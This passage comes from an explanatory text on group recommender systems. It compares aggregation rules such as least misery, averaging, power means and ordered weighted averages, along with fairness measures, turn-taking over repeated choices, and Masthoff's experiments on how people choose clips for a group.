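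The three winners are the items John rated 10. Masthoff points out that Adam, unlike John, never uses the top of the scale. Adam's four favourites, which he rates 9, therefore can't win, and he could lower any of his ratings without changing the result. Under this rule, a generous rater can decide for the whole group without any influence from a cautious one.

Predicted ratings can make it even harder to separate the items at the top. Nguyen, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus-Driven Group Recommendation on Sparse Explicit Feedback*, note that when people have rated few items, and mostly highly, collaborative filtering tends to predict similarly high ratings for many items. Most pleasure then ranks these items by tiny differences, which may be only prediction error.

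### What prediction errors do to each rule

Prediction errors affect the rules differently even if predictions are too high as often as too low. Suppose five people are choosing from ten films. All five would give the same film a 7 and the other nine a 5. The system predicts each rating separately. It is right 80% of the time, 3 points too high 10% of the time and 3 points too low 10% of the time.

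| Rule | Chance of picking a worse film |
|---|---|
| Most pleasure | 59% |
| Least misery | 41% |
| Additive utilitarian | 4% |
| Approval voting, threshold 6 | 1% |
| Approval voting, threshold 8 | 90% |

Most pleasure goes wrong when the system predicts an 8 for one of the weaker films and doesn't predict a 10 for the best one. At least one of the 45 predictions for the weaker films is almost certain to be an 8, so most pleasure tends to pick a film that the system has overestimated. Least misery goes wrong when any of the five predictions for the best film is too low, because there is almost always a weaker film with no predictions that are too low.

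A single error changes a film's average by only 0.6 points, and errors in opposite directions cancel out, so choosing by the sum rarely gives the wrong film. Approval voting does even better with a threshold that separates 5 from 7. With a threshold of 8, only overestimated ratings count as approvals, and the choice is no better than random.

*Neural Group Recommendation Based on a Probabilistic Semantic Aggregation* (2023) compared ways of combining the members of a group inside neural networks. Averaging also performed best here, with a weighting method called softmax close behind, and errors grew with group size. This is only modest support for averaging, because the average is the single number with the smallest total squared distance from the members' ratings, so a measure of error across all members favours it.

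### One formula from the worst rating to the best

Least misery, the average and most pleasure are all cases of one formula, the power mean. We raise each rating to a power p, average the results, and undo the power:

Mₚ(i) = ((sum of r(u, i)ᵖ over all members u) / n)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of members. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p grows, the highest rating dominates. For W, we can take Ana's 10 outside the brackets:

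Mₚ(W) = 10 × ((1 + 0.2ᵖ + 0.3ᵖ + 0.4ᵖ + 0.3ᵖ) / 5)^(1/p)

As p grows, the terms after the 1 approach 0, which leaves approximately 10 × (1/5)^(1/p), and this approaches 10. By the same reasoning, the mean approaches the lowest rating as p goes to minus infinity. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the mean approaches the nth root of the product of the ratings, so the items rank in the order of their products.

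| p | W | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity (least misery) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 3 | X |
| −2 | 3.03 | 5 | 2.12 | 4.87 | X |
| −1 | 3.30 | 5 | 3 | 5.45 | Z |
| 0 (product) | 3.73 | 5 | 4.19 | 6.14 | Z |
| 1 (average) | 4.4 | 5 | 5 | 6.8 | Z |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5 | 5.39 | 7.32 | Z |
| 12 | 8.74 | 5 | 5.89 | 8.62 | W |
| Plus infinity (most pleasure) | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 | W |

X wins when p is below about −1.75, Z wins from there to about 10.4, and W wins above that. Y never wins. Approval voting doesn't belong to this family, because it only counts how many ratings reach the threshold.

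The value of p determines how much a small gain for someone at 3 counts relative to the same gain for someone at 9. The gain at 3 counts 3^(1 − p) times as much, which is equal weight at p = 1, three times as much at p = 0 and nine times at p = −1. To prefer X to Z, a group has to count the gain at 3 more than 20 times as heavily as the gain at 9. To prefer W, it has to count the gain at 9 about 30,000 times as heavily as the gain at 3, so by this measure choosing W takes a far more extreme view than choosing X.

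### Multiplying instead of adding

The product rule makes losses at the bottom of the scale count for more. Masthoff's item A ranks sixth under the sum but ninth out of ten under the product, because Adam's rating of 1 leaves it with only 100 points.

However, no single member has an automatic veto. Z wins the restaurant example with a product of 8,748, against 3,125 for X. If Eli lowered his rating of Z from 3 to 2, Z would still win with 5,832. If he lowered it to 1, the product would fall to 2,916 and the group would go to X.

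Multiplying the ratings also removes the advantage of marking on a longer scale. If Eli marks out of 100 instead of 10, every product becomes ten times as large and the order stays the same. But the designer has to decide where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 9, a single lowest rating would reduce the product to 0, so everyone would have a veto.

### Weights for positions

A second family of rules, ordered weighted averages, assigns weights to positions in the sorted ratings instead of changing the ratings. Ronald Yager introduced it in 1988. We sort an item's ratings from lowest to highest, multiply each by the weight for its position, and add the results. The weights add up to 1. Least misery puts all the weight on the lowest position, most pleasure puts it all on the highest, and the average spreads it equally.

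Suppose the weights, from the lowest rating to the highest, are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Z scores 5.1, X 5, Y 4 and W 2.7. If we change the weights to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, Z drops to 4.5 and X wins. A designer can therefore protect the worst-off members without ignoring everyone else, but has to choose four weights for a group of five. The fifth is fixed because the weights must sum to 1.

Weights for positions work differently from weights for people. *Group Recommender Systems* says that adjusting ratings for expertise may work with a sum or a product but doesn't really work with least misery or most pleasure. For example, doubling Eli's ratings would turn his 3 for Z into a 6, which under least misery would hide his objection instead of making it count for more.

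Ordered weighted averages don't need a true zero, because adding the same number to everyone's ratings leaves the order of the films unchanged. But an indifferent member can affect the result. Suppose the weights for three people, from the lowest rating to the highest, are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Dee rates two films 2 and 4, and Eli rates them 9 and 4. If Ana rates both films 1, the second wins, 2.2 to 2.1. If she rates both 10, the first wins, 4.9 to 4.6. Ana's ratings change the result because they change which weights apply to Dee's and Eli's. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2001) discuss a wider class of rules that treat people according to their rank in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability*.

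Nguyen and colleagues use a more general formula called the Choquet integral. It starts with the lowest rating and adds each step up to the next one, multiplied by a weight for the set of members who gave at least that higher rating. For Z this is 3, plus 1 times the weight of the four people other than Eli, plus 5 times the weight of Ana, Ben and Cam. If each set's weight is its share of the group, the result is the average: 3 + 0.8 + 3 = 6.8. The formula can give two friends more or less influence together than they have separately. But five people form 32 possible sets, and only the empty set and the whole group have fixed weights, so someone must choose or calculate the other 30.

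### Subtracting disagreement

In 2009, Sihem Amer-Yahia and colleagues proposed scoring items by both how much the group likes them and how much its members disagree. A simple version is:

score(i) = average rating − λ × average difference between two members' ratings

λ sets the size of the penalty. The ratings of Z differ by 3.4 points on average across the ten pairs of members, and the ratings of X don't differ at all. Z therefore scores 6.8 − 3.4λ and X scores 5, so X wins when λ is above about 0.53.

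Unlike the sum, this formula accounts for how widely the ratings are spread, but too large a penalty can make the recommendation worse. Imagine a fifth restaurant that is just like X except that Eli rates it 10. It dominates X, with an average of 6 and an average difference of 2. If λ is above 0.5, X still scores higher, because Eli's higher rating increases the penalty by more than it raises the average. Any penalty large enough to move the group from Z to X would therefore also put X ahead of this better restaurant.

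The limit of 0.5 applies to groups of any size, because the score is an ordered weighted average. With five members and λ = 0.5, the weights are again 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A λ above 0.5 makes the weight on the highest rating negative.

### Average without misery, and what MusicFX really did

Average without misery removes every item that any member rates below a cut-off, then picks the highest average among the rest. It avoids items that one person hates, which the sum can choose, and it doesn't give up a large gain to avoid a mild dislike, as least misery can. A cut-off of 3 removes W and Y, and the group goes to Z. A cut-off of 4 leaves only X, so the choice between Z and X depends on whether the designer considers a 3 tolerable. A cut-off of 6 leaves nothing.

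The rule must remove any item with a rating below the cut-off, not just the low rating itself. *Recent Developments in Recommender Systems* describes ratings below the cut-off as excluded from the average, and a programmer could take this literally and drop only those ratings. With a cut-off of 5, Ana's 10 would then be W's only remaining rating, and W would win.

Masthoff gives MusicFX as an example of average without misery. Members rated 91 music stations from −2 (hate) to +2 (love). The system added 2 to each rating, squared the result and added up the points for everyone present. It then chose at random among the top few stations, with each station's chance proportional to its points. The random choice let people who always exercised at the same time hear something other than the majority's favourite. Staff had to decide how many stations to include in the draw.

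McCarthy and Anagnost squared the ratings to widen the gap between popular and less popular stations. But squaring also favours stations that divide people. One person who loves a station and one who hates it together contribute 16 points, while two people who are indifferent contribute 8. Summing the squares is in effect a power mean with p = 2, which lies between the average and most pleasure.

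The filter for hated stations, which members exploited to change the music, was a separate setting. McCarthy and Anagnost advised staff to switch it off after the first day. When staff tried it again and about ten people were present, it usually left only one or two stations, and sometimes none. Three members had each given the lowest rating to 88 of the 91 stations, so any one of them could reduce the choice to three stations.

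Without the filter, manipulation was harder. Two people once raised their ratings of polka from −2 to +2 to see if they could get it played, but seven others were present and polka didn't make the shortlist. Under most pleasure, a single +2 would have put polka in first place, either alone or tied.

After six weeks, 71 members answered a survey, and 71% of them preferred the new music while 7% thought it was worse. From the system's logs, McCarthy and Anagnost calculated an average satisfaction of 0.64 on the scale from −2 to +2, compared with an estimated 0.44 if staff had kept playing the three old stations. Since the filter was mostly off, these results are evidence for adding squared ratings and drawing at random, not for average without misery. MusicFX was compared only with the old stations, so we can't tell whether members would have been happier with a different rule.

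## Measuring fairness and agreement, in one choice and over many

MusicFX's designers could ask members whether they liked the new music. Researchers who compare rules often have no real groups to ask, so they calculate how fair a choice is from the ratings. They can do this in several ways, which can rank the same restaurants differently.

### Five measures of one dinner

*Top-N Group Recommendations with Fairness* (Sacharidis, 2019) lists four measures from earlier work, all calculated from each member's satisfaction: the lowest satisfaction, the ratio of the lowest to the highest, the variance and Jain's index. A fifth measure is the gap between the highest and the lowest. For a single dinner, we can use a member's rating as their satisfaction.

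The variance is the average squared distance between the members' ratings and the group's average. Jain's index, in the form that Nguyen and colleagues use, is:

Jain's index = (sum of ratings)² / (number of members × sum of squared ratings)

It is 1 when all members are equally satisfied. If one of five members had all the satisfaction, it would be 1/5.

| | Average | Lowest | Gap | Ratio | Variance | Jain's index |
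|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4.4 | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 8.24 | 0.701 |
| X | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.862 |
| Z | 6.8 | 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 7.36 | 0.863 |

X comes first on all five measures of fairness, but the order of the rest depends on the measure. Y is second on the gap and the variance, and last on the lowest rating and the ratio. Y and Z almost tie on Jain's index. The index equals 1 / (1 + variance / average²), so Z's higher average nearly offsets its higher variance.

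The ratio and Jain's index also depend on where the scale starts. If members rated from 0 to 9 instead of 1 to 10, every rating would fall by one point. The gaps and variances wouldn't change, but Y's ratio would fall from 0.17 to 0.

All five members rate X the same, but Ana, Ben and Cam each rate Z four points higher. The gap, the ratio, the variance and Jain's index would give the same perfect score to a restaurant that all five members rated 1. Only the lowest rating would show that the members disliked it. A researcher who uses one of the other four measures therefore also needs to measure the members' overall satisfaction.

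### Equal ratings, unequal sacrifices

The members all rate X the same, but they don't all give up the same amount to go there. Eli gets a favourite, while Ana gets a dinner rated 5 instead of 10. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), an overview of the field, describes a measure that accounts for this by dividing the quality of what a member receives in the group by the quality of what they would have received alone. For one dinner, we can divide each member's rating of a restaurant by their rating of their favourite.

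| | Ana | Ben | Cam | Dee | Eli | Lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| X | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Z | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | **0.60** | **0.40** |

Z is now the fairest choice on both measures in the table, and it also has the best ratio, variance and Jain's index. Although Z favoured the majority on the original ratings, the largest sacrifice by any one person is now smaller with Z than with the other restaurants.

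This result depends on treating Eli's 5 for X as complete satisfaction, which hides how badly off he is if he doesn't like any of the four restaurants.

### Similar ratings and willingness to go along

Researchers often use "agreement" or "consensus" to mean that members' ratings are similar. A common measure is the average difference between two members' ratings, which some rules also use as a penalty. It is 0 for X, 2 for Y, and 3.4 for both W and Z.

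But friends choosing a restaurant need one that everyone is willing to go to, even if some like it more than others. Suppose all five will go anywhere they rate 3 or higher. Everyone would then accept X and Z, but Ben would refuse W and Eli would refuse Y. The average difference doesn't show which restaurants everyone would accept, since it is the same for W and Z and smaller for Y than for Z.

Willingness also depends on things the ratings don't include, such as who gave way last time, so asking people directly measures it more accurately than any calculation from the ratings.

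### Something for everyone in a list

A group that chooses several items can please different members with different items. *Fairness in Package-to-Group Recommendations* (Serbos, Qi and colleagues, 2017) studies packages that a group consumes together, such as the stops on a holiday. It calls a package fair to a member if it contains enough items that satisfy that member, and it defines "satisfy" in two ways.

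Under proportionality, an item satisfies a member if it is near the top of that member's ratings, for example in the top 5%. The package's score is the share of members who are satisfied by at least m of its items, where m is often 1. Suppose our five friends are planning two dinners, and a restaurant satisfies anyone who has it in their top two. Z satisfies Ana, Ben and Cam, and X satisfies Dee and Eli, so going once to each gives a perfect score when m is 1.

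Under envy-freeness, an item satisfies a member if their rating of it is among the highest in the group. The term comes from economics, where people divide goods and may envy each other's shares. Here everyone gets the same dinner, so members "envy" those who enjoy it more, as Eli envies the other four at Y.

Unless ratings tie, the members of a group can't all be among the highest raters of every item. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) explains that researchers therefore usually require each member to be free of envy for only some of the items. *Enumerating Fair Packages for Group Recommendations* (2021) points out that an envy-free package is still useless if all the members dislike what is in it.

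Proportionality has the advantage of comparing each member's ratings only with that member's other ratings, so it doesn't matter whether a 7 from Pete means more than a 9 from Tim. Envy-freeness depends entirely on comparing ratings between members.

In a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, Serbos (2017) gives an example of how choosing items one at a time can fail. One person rates three items 2, 2 and 4, and another rates them 5, 4 and 1. For a package of two, least misery and adding the ratings both select the first two items. The first person then gets 4 points and nothing they like, while the second gets 9 points. A package of the first and third items gives each person 6 points and one item they like.

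Finding the package with the highest proportionality is computationally hard when there are many items. Serbos builds a package one item at a time, each time adding the item that satisfies the most members who don't yet have a satisfying item. When each member needs only one satisfying item, the resulting package always satisfies at least 63% as many members as the best possible package.

### Tests that assume their own answer

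Serbos tested four such step-by-step methods on Yelp ratings of restaurants, shops and other venues in Phoenix. Each method had a different goal: proportionality, envy-freeness, the average rating or the lowest rating. The groups had 4 to 16 members, chosen for their different tastes. The data contained about 476,000 real ratings, and a recommender predicted about 53 million more.

As Serbos expected, each method did best on the measure it was built to maximise. The least-misery method had the highest minimum rating but did little better than a random choice on proportionality and envy-freeness. The two fairness methods had low minimum ratings. Whether least misery looks fair in this test therefore depends on whether a researcher measures fairness by proportionality or by the minimum rating.

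The result for the average rating is more informative, because the two fairness methods came close to the best score without optimizing for it. In these groups, giving more members something they liked lowered average satisfaction only slightly.

Other measures favour one rule by definition. Nguyen and colleagues calculate a group error, the distance between an item's group score and the average of the members' ratings. The average rule always has an error of zero, however unhappy the members are. Basu Roy and colleagues measure a group's satisfaction by the same rule that picks the items, so under least misery a group's satisfaction equals its lowest rating. This suits their purpose of sorting people into groups for a given rule, but it can't show which rule is better.

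*A Detailed Performance Evaluation of Aggregation-based Group Recommender Systems* (Ceh-Varela, Cao and Lauw, 2021) is one of the broadest comparisons. It combined ten rules, including all four standard ones, with seven ways of predicting ratings. The data were film ratings from MovieLens and six sets of Amazon reviews of products from tools to groceries. Each test used 100 artificial groups. The groups fell into four size classes, from 2–6 members to more than 50, but the comparison of the ten rules used small random groups.

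The sum, the average, average without misery and the product did best in most cases. Approval voting and most pleasure often ranked items badly on the Amazon data. Ties may partly explain this, since most Amazon ratings are 4 or 5 and the approval threshold was 3. In the published version of the study, Ceh-Varela and colleagues conclude that the average produces better results.

The study uses four measures: the average overlap between the group's list and each member's personal list, how highly rated the items at the top of the group's list are, how varied that list is, and how much of the members' combined personal lists it covers. None of these measures fairness, because a rule could score well on all four while the same person lost out every time. The study is good evidence that averaging suits members on average, but it provides little evidence about how averaging would treat Dee and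 Eli.

Results from different studies are also hard to combine. *Bridging the Rift* (Peska, Delic and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 110 recent papers, found that research on merging members' preferences and research on merging their individual recommendations now have little in common, with different data, goals and baseline methods.

### Taking turns over five dinners

Fairness should be easier to achieve over repeated choices, because a member who is disappointed by one choice can be favored in a later one. Sacharidis found that fair recommendations became easier to produce as lists grew longer, and harder as groups grew larger.

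The simplest way to share out the wins is for members to take turns picking their favourite item, which the literature calls the "Fairness" strategy. *Ensuring Fairness in Group Recommendations by Rank-Sensitive Balancing of Relevance* (Kaya, Bridge and Tintarev, 2020) describes a version in which nobody can pick an item that is already on the list, so whoever picks last in one round picks first in the next.

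Our five friends can go to the same restaurant more than once, so each can always choose a favourite. Over five dinners, Ana picks W, Ben and Cam each pick Z, Dee picks Y and Eli picks X. The table compares this plan with always going to Z and with always going to X.

| Plan | Ana | Ben | Cam | Dee | Eli | Total | Gap | Members who get a favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z every time | 45 | 45 | 45 | 20 | 15 | 170 | 30 | 2 |
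| Turn-taking | 39 | 31 | 32 | 23 | 15 | 140 | 24 | 5 |
| X every time | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 125 | 0 | 1 |

Turn-taking gives everyone one favourite, so it scores perfectly on proportionality if only favourites count. But Eli still gets 15 points, the same as if the group had gone to Z every time, because he gains 2 points on his own night at X and loses 2 on Dee's night at Y. Dee gains 3 points overall, while Ana, Ben and Cam together lose 33. The gap shrinks from 30 to 24 only because the members with the most points lose some.

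Equal turns don't bring equal satisfaction, because most of a member's satisfaction comes from other people's turns, and someone with unusual tastes enjoys those less. Ana gets 29 points from the four dinners that others choose, and Eli gets 10. Ana likes Ben and Cam's favourite almost as much as her own, while Eli likes none of the others' choices.

Going to X every time gives equal satisfaction, but it has the lowest total of the three plans. No plan can give Eli more than 25 points, because he doesn't rate any of the four restaurants above 5. Finding a fifth restaurant might help him more than changing the rule.

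Using these totals also means assuming that a good dinner makes up for a bad one. Nobody rates Z below 3, but turn-taking includes one dinner that Ben rates 2 and one that Eli rates 1. If a single miserable evening could make someone leave the group, turn-taking would be the riskier plan, even though it gives everyone a favourite.

### Balancing a list from the top down

Kaya and colleagues propose a method that tracks who already has something they like. They want the first item to be as balanced as possible, then the first two together to be balanced, then the first three, and so on. This matters because a group may look only at the top of the list.

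In their example, three group members rate five films from 0 to 5. A film is relevant to a member who rates it 4 or higher.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Film 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Film 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Film 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Film 5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

For a list of three, the average and least misery both produce films 1, 2 and 3, though in a different order. None of these is relevant to member 3. Turn-taking produces films 1, 2 and 4. Film 4 is relevant to member 3, but it comes last.

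The new method first estimates how likely each film is to suit each member. It gives each of a member's top three films one point for every film ranked below it in the three, so they get 2, 1 and 0 points. Dividing by the total of 3 gives probabilities of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. For members 1 and 2, film 1 has a probability of 2/3 and film 2 has 1/3. For member 3, film 4 has 2/3 and film 3 has 1/3. All other probabilities are 0.

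The method then adds one film at a time. It chooses the film that most increases the expected number of members who have at least one suitable film. If p(u, i) is the probability that film i suits member u, the gain from adding film i is:

gain(i) = sum over all members u of p(u, i) × (the probability that no film already on the list suits u)

| Step | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Choice |
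|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **4/3** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Film 1 |
| 2 | – | 2/9 | 1/3 | **2/3** | Film 4 |
| 3 | – | **2/9** | 1/9 | – | Film 2 |

At first, film 1 has the largest gain because it probably suits two members. Once it is on the list, there is only a 1/3 chance that members 1 and 2 still have nothing suitable. The gain from film 2 therefore falls from 2/3 to 2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Member 3 still has nothing, so film 4 keeps its full gain of 2/3 and comes next. Film 2 takes the last place. (The paper prints 2/27 and 1/27 for the last step, but its formula gives 2/9 and 1/9. The choice is the same.)

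The final list contains the same films as turn-taking, but member 3 finds a relevant one in second place instead of third.

Kaya and colleagues tested the method on film and music data with artificial groups of two to eight people, using 1,000 groups for each combination of group size and type. They hid some of each person's real ratings or downloads, produced a list of 20 items for the group and checked which hidden items it contained. The table shows the share of members in groups of eight who found none of their hidden favourites among the 20 films.

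| | Similar tastes | Random members | Divergent tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 14.6% | 27.9% | 30.1% |
| Turn-taking | 8.4% | 22.7% | 25.3% |
| Kaya and colleagues' method | 7.8% | 21.6% | 24.1% |

Most of the improvement over the average comes from turn-taking alone. But in random and divergent groups, turn-taking's lists scored worse than the average's on a standard measure of how many relevant films a member finds and how near the top they are. The new method beat both on this measure. Least misery did worse than every other method throughout, so Kaya and colleagues left its results out of the paper.

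The new method tries to minimise something close to the share of members who find nothing, so its success on that measure is unsurprising. Its better ranking is stronger evidence, but that result depends on how the test was designed.

Peska and Malecek (2021), in *Coupled or Decoupled Evaluation for Group Recommendation Methods?*, compared eight methods on the same two datasets with two kinds of test. One used hidden real ratings, as Kaya and colleagues had. The other treated the recommender's predicted ratings as the truth. For groups of eight people with similar tastes, the ranking scores on the film data were:

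| | Hidden real ratings | Predicted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.175 | **0.569** |
| Turn-taking | 0.176 | 0.430 |
| Kaya and colleagues' method | **0.203** | 0.497 |

Scores can't be compared across columns, but the methods' rankings can. Of the eight methods, Kaya and colleagues' came first in one test and the average came first in the other. The scores from the two tests had a correlation of −0.29, so methods that did well in one tended to do badly in the other. For groups with divergent tastes, the correlation was mostly positive, but a different method still came first in each test.

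Peska and Malecek suggest that both tests are biased. People have mostly rated popular films, and recommenders tend to put popular films at the top of personal lists. Hidden ratings therefore favor methods that pick from the top of each member's list, and may miss a lesser-known film that everyone would have enjoyed. Predicted ratings include such films, but if the recommender predicts ratings that are too high, compromises look better than they are. Without data from real groups, we can't tell which test is more accurate.

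### Making up for last time

A group that meets every week has to balance its choices as it makes them, whereas a list can be balanced in advance. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) describes systems that give more weight to members whose preferences the group has recently disregarded, so a member's weight changes with how well recent choices matched their preferences.

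Suppose each member starts with a weight of 1, and the group goes to the restaurant with the highest weighted sum of ratings. A member's weight rises by 2 after any dinner they rate at least 2 points below their favourite, and returns to 1 after any other dinner. The table shows only X and Z because W and Y never win.

| Dinner | Weight of Ana, Ben and Cam | Weight of Dee and Eli | X | Z | Choice |
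|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 34 | Z |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 45 | 48 | Z |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 65 | 62 | X |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 55 | 88 | Z |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 45 | 48 | Z |

After two dinners at Z, Dee and Eli have enough weight to move the group to X. Over the five dinners, the members get 41, 41, 41, 21 and 17 points, a total of 161. This plan has a higher total than turn-taking, gives Eli more points and leaves the same gap of 24. But Ana and Dee never get their favourites, and Dee gets 2 points fewer than under turn-taking. Members also have a new reason to lie, because someone who pretends to be disappointed gains influence over the next choice.

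The size of the increase matters. If weights rose by 1 instead of 2, X would only tie with Z at the fourth dinner.

*Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* describes another approach, which aims both for high satisfaction over the whole sequence and for a small gap between the most and least satisfied members. One way to pursue both aims is to mix the average with least misery, and to give least misery more weight when the gap is large:

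score(i) = (1 − α) × average rating + α × lowest rating

Suppose α is the gap after the previous dinner, with satisfaction measured relative to each member's favourite. It starts at 0, so the group goes to Z, which leaves a gap of 0.40. At the second dinner, that gap lowers Z's score from 6.8 to 0.6 × 6.8 + 0.4 × 3 = 5.28, but X scores only 5. The gap therefore stays at 0.40, and the group chooses Z every week. X would win only if α rose above about 0.47.

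## What people choose when they decide for a group

Simulations can't show which measure of fairness people care about, but the choices people make for a group might. Masthoff studied these choices in two experiments, using John, Adam and Mary's ratings of ten video clips. A rating of 1 means the viewer hates the clip's subject, and a 10 means the viewer likes it very much.

| Clip | John | Adam | Mary | Sum | Lowest | Highest |
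|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 21 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 7 | 22 | 6 | 9 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 9 | 26 | 7 | 10 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 8 | 9 |
| G | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 | 5 | 6 |
| H | 8 | 9 | 6 | 23 | 6 | 9 |
| I | 10 | 3 | 7 | 20 | 3 | 10 |
| J | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 | 6 | 8 |

John and Mary have fairly similar tastes, and Adam often disagrees with them. Masthoff included clip A, which John and Mary love and Adam hates, to see how much people care about avoiding misery.

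### Thirty-nine students choose the clips

In the first experiment, 39 final-year computing students decided which clips a group of three people should watch together if they had time for only one, then for two, and so on up to seven. Masthoff had the students choose for other people so that they wouldn't defend their own tastes, and asked them to give reasons. Most added one clip to their previous answer each time, so their answers formed a ranked list of seven clips.

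Masthoff told 21 of the students that Adam was an 81-year-old grandfather and that the other two group members were about 30. She expected these students to favour Adam out of respect, but their choices didn't differ significantly from those of the other 18. One of the 21 said that Adam's scores mattered less because of his age.

Seven students followed the average exactly, five followed least misery and five followed average without misery. Six more followed least misery until the last clip. The other 16 had deviated from every rule before the last clip.

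These groups of students were less different than they sound. All three rules put D, E, F, H and J in the first five places, though not always in the same order. They differ mainly in the last two clips.

| Rule | Sixth clip | Seventh clip | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A | I | 7 |
| Least misery | G | B | 5 |
| Average without misery, cut-off 4 | B | G | 3 |
| Average without misery, cut-off 3 | I | B | 2 |
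| Least misery until the last clip | G | A or I | 6 |

Other evidence suggests that some students actually used these rules. Those who followed the average tended to write sums on their papers, and one student described trying to please everyone while keeping every rating at five or above.

The six students who followed least misery until the last clip would have chosen B if they had kept to it, since Adam likes B and the others don't. Instead, three chose A and three chose I, although Adam dislikes both. One wrote that Adam would "just have to put up with it", and another that "Mary seems to lose out in most clips, so A is for her". The first six clips on their lists had no rating below 5, so these students may have felt that the group could now accept a clip that one person hated. Two other students put A much earlier for a similar reason, which was that Adam would get to see F.

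Nobody gave approval voting as a reason, but 13 lists fit the rule with a threshold of 6, and 11 fit it with a threshold of 7. This is weak evidence that anyone was counting approvals. With a threshold of 6, the same five clips tie for first place with three approvals each, and A, G and I come next with two, so a list fits if it starts with the five in any order and ends with any two of the other three. The 13 students whose lists fit at this threshold are the seven who followed the average and the six who departed from least misery at the last clip.

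The most pleasure method fits none of the students' lists. It puts A, E and I in the first three places, but all 39 students put F first or second. A majority of the viewers, John and Mary, prefer A to F, so the students weren't following the majority either.

### Choosing the worse clip

Ten students broke the Pareto rule by putting a clip ahead of one that dominates it. Two of them broke it only by choosing J before H. The ratings of those two clips differ only by one point in Adam's score, and the clips tie under least misery.

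The other eight chose G before D. John rates both clips 6, but Adam rates D three points higher than G, and Mary two points higher. Two students said they had looked at how far apart the ratings were. G's ratings of 6, 6 and 5 are closer together than D's 6, 9 and 7, and G does better on the gap, the ratio, the variance and Jain's index.

Masthoff concludes that these students thought fairness more important than pleasure. If so, some people do make the mistake those four measures allow, preferring equal ratings to higher ones. But with ten clips and seven questions, some of the eight may not have compared G with D.

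### Twenty-two people judge the result

In the second experiment, Masthoff gave people finished sequences of clips to judge instead of asking them to choose. Twenty-two academic staff imagined watching the clips with two friends, taking John's ratings as their own and Adam's and Mary's as their friends'. Each person judged three sequences, rating how satisfied each viewer would be on a scale from 1 to 7. Each sequence had only seven or eight judges.

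Masthoff tested nine sequences, none of which came from approval voting. The table shows the five that came from rules discussed here, with the sum of each viewer's ratings.

| Rule | Sequence | John | Adam | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive utilitarian | E F H D J A | 51 | 43 | 46 |
| Average without misery | E F H D J B | 45 | 51 | 41 |
| Product | F E H J D I | 51 | 45 | 43 |
| Least misery | F E H J D G | 47 | 48 | 41 |
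| Most pleasure | A E I B D F | 49 | 38 | 46 |

The product rule did best. Its sequence was the only one that no judge rated below 4 for any viewer, and its average score was above 5 for all three viewers. The sequences from additive utilitarian, average without misery and most pleasure also left no viewer dissatisfied on average. Least misery's sequence left at least one viewer dissatisfied on average, and Masthoff suggested dropping the rule from further study.

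Four of these sequences share clips D, E, F, H and J and differ mainly in whether the sixth clip is A, B, I or G. The product rule's success so depends on a handful of people's opinion of I, which has ratings of 10, 3 and 7. Average without misery would have chosen the same six clips as the product rule if its cut-off had been 3 instead of 4. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether multiplying the ratings is better than adding them and setting a low minimum.

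### How a longer sequence helps most pleasure

If the group watches only one clip, most pleasure may well choose A, which Adam rated 1. With six clips, everyone sees at least one favourite. The rule soon runs out of clips rated 10 and moves on to those rated 9, which include all of Adam's favourites. Adam has to sit through A and I before he sees B, D and F. John sees all three of his favourites, and Mary sees A, her only 10.

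This works only if the sequence is long enough. After three clips, Adam would have seen a 1, a 7 and a 3.

Favourites mattered more to the judges than Masthoff had expected. Almost all of them mentioned whether a sequence included a viewer's favourite clips, and many said they gave a low mark because clip A was missing. Least misery's sequence leaves out clips A and I, so John sees one of his three favourites and Mary sees none of hers. The product rule's sequence also leaves out A, but it includes two of John's favourites.

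The judges also seemed to dislike G because nobody enjoys it. They thought Mary would be significantly less satisfied with the least misery sequence than with the average without misery sequence. Apart from order, the two differ only in that the first has G where the second has B, and Mary rates both 5. Masthoff suggests that the judges minded B less because Adam at least enjoys it, and that missing A seemed worse when the group watched G instead.

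Six judges mentioned the order of the clips. One imagined Adam facing his two least favourite clips at the start: "Then he gave up and went away." Another objected to ending on a clip that Adam hates. But when Masthoff tested the same five clips in three different orders, the scores didn't differ significantly.

### The rule people use and the result they like

Eleven of the 39 students followed least misery at least as far as the sixth clip, but the judges disliked the sequence it produced. The judges found the most pleasure sequence acceptable, though no student followed that rule. A designer who copied the rules that people use would therefore have kept least misery and rejected most pleasure.

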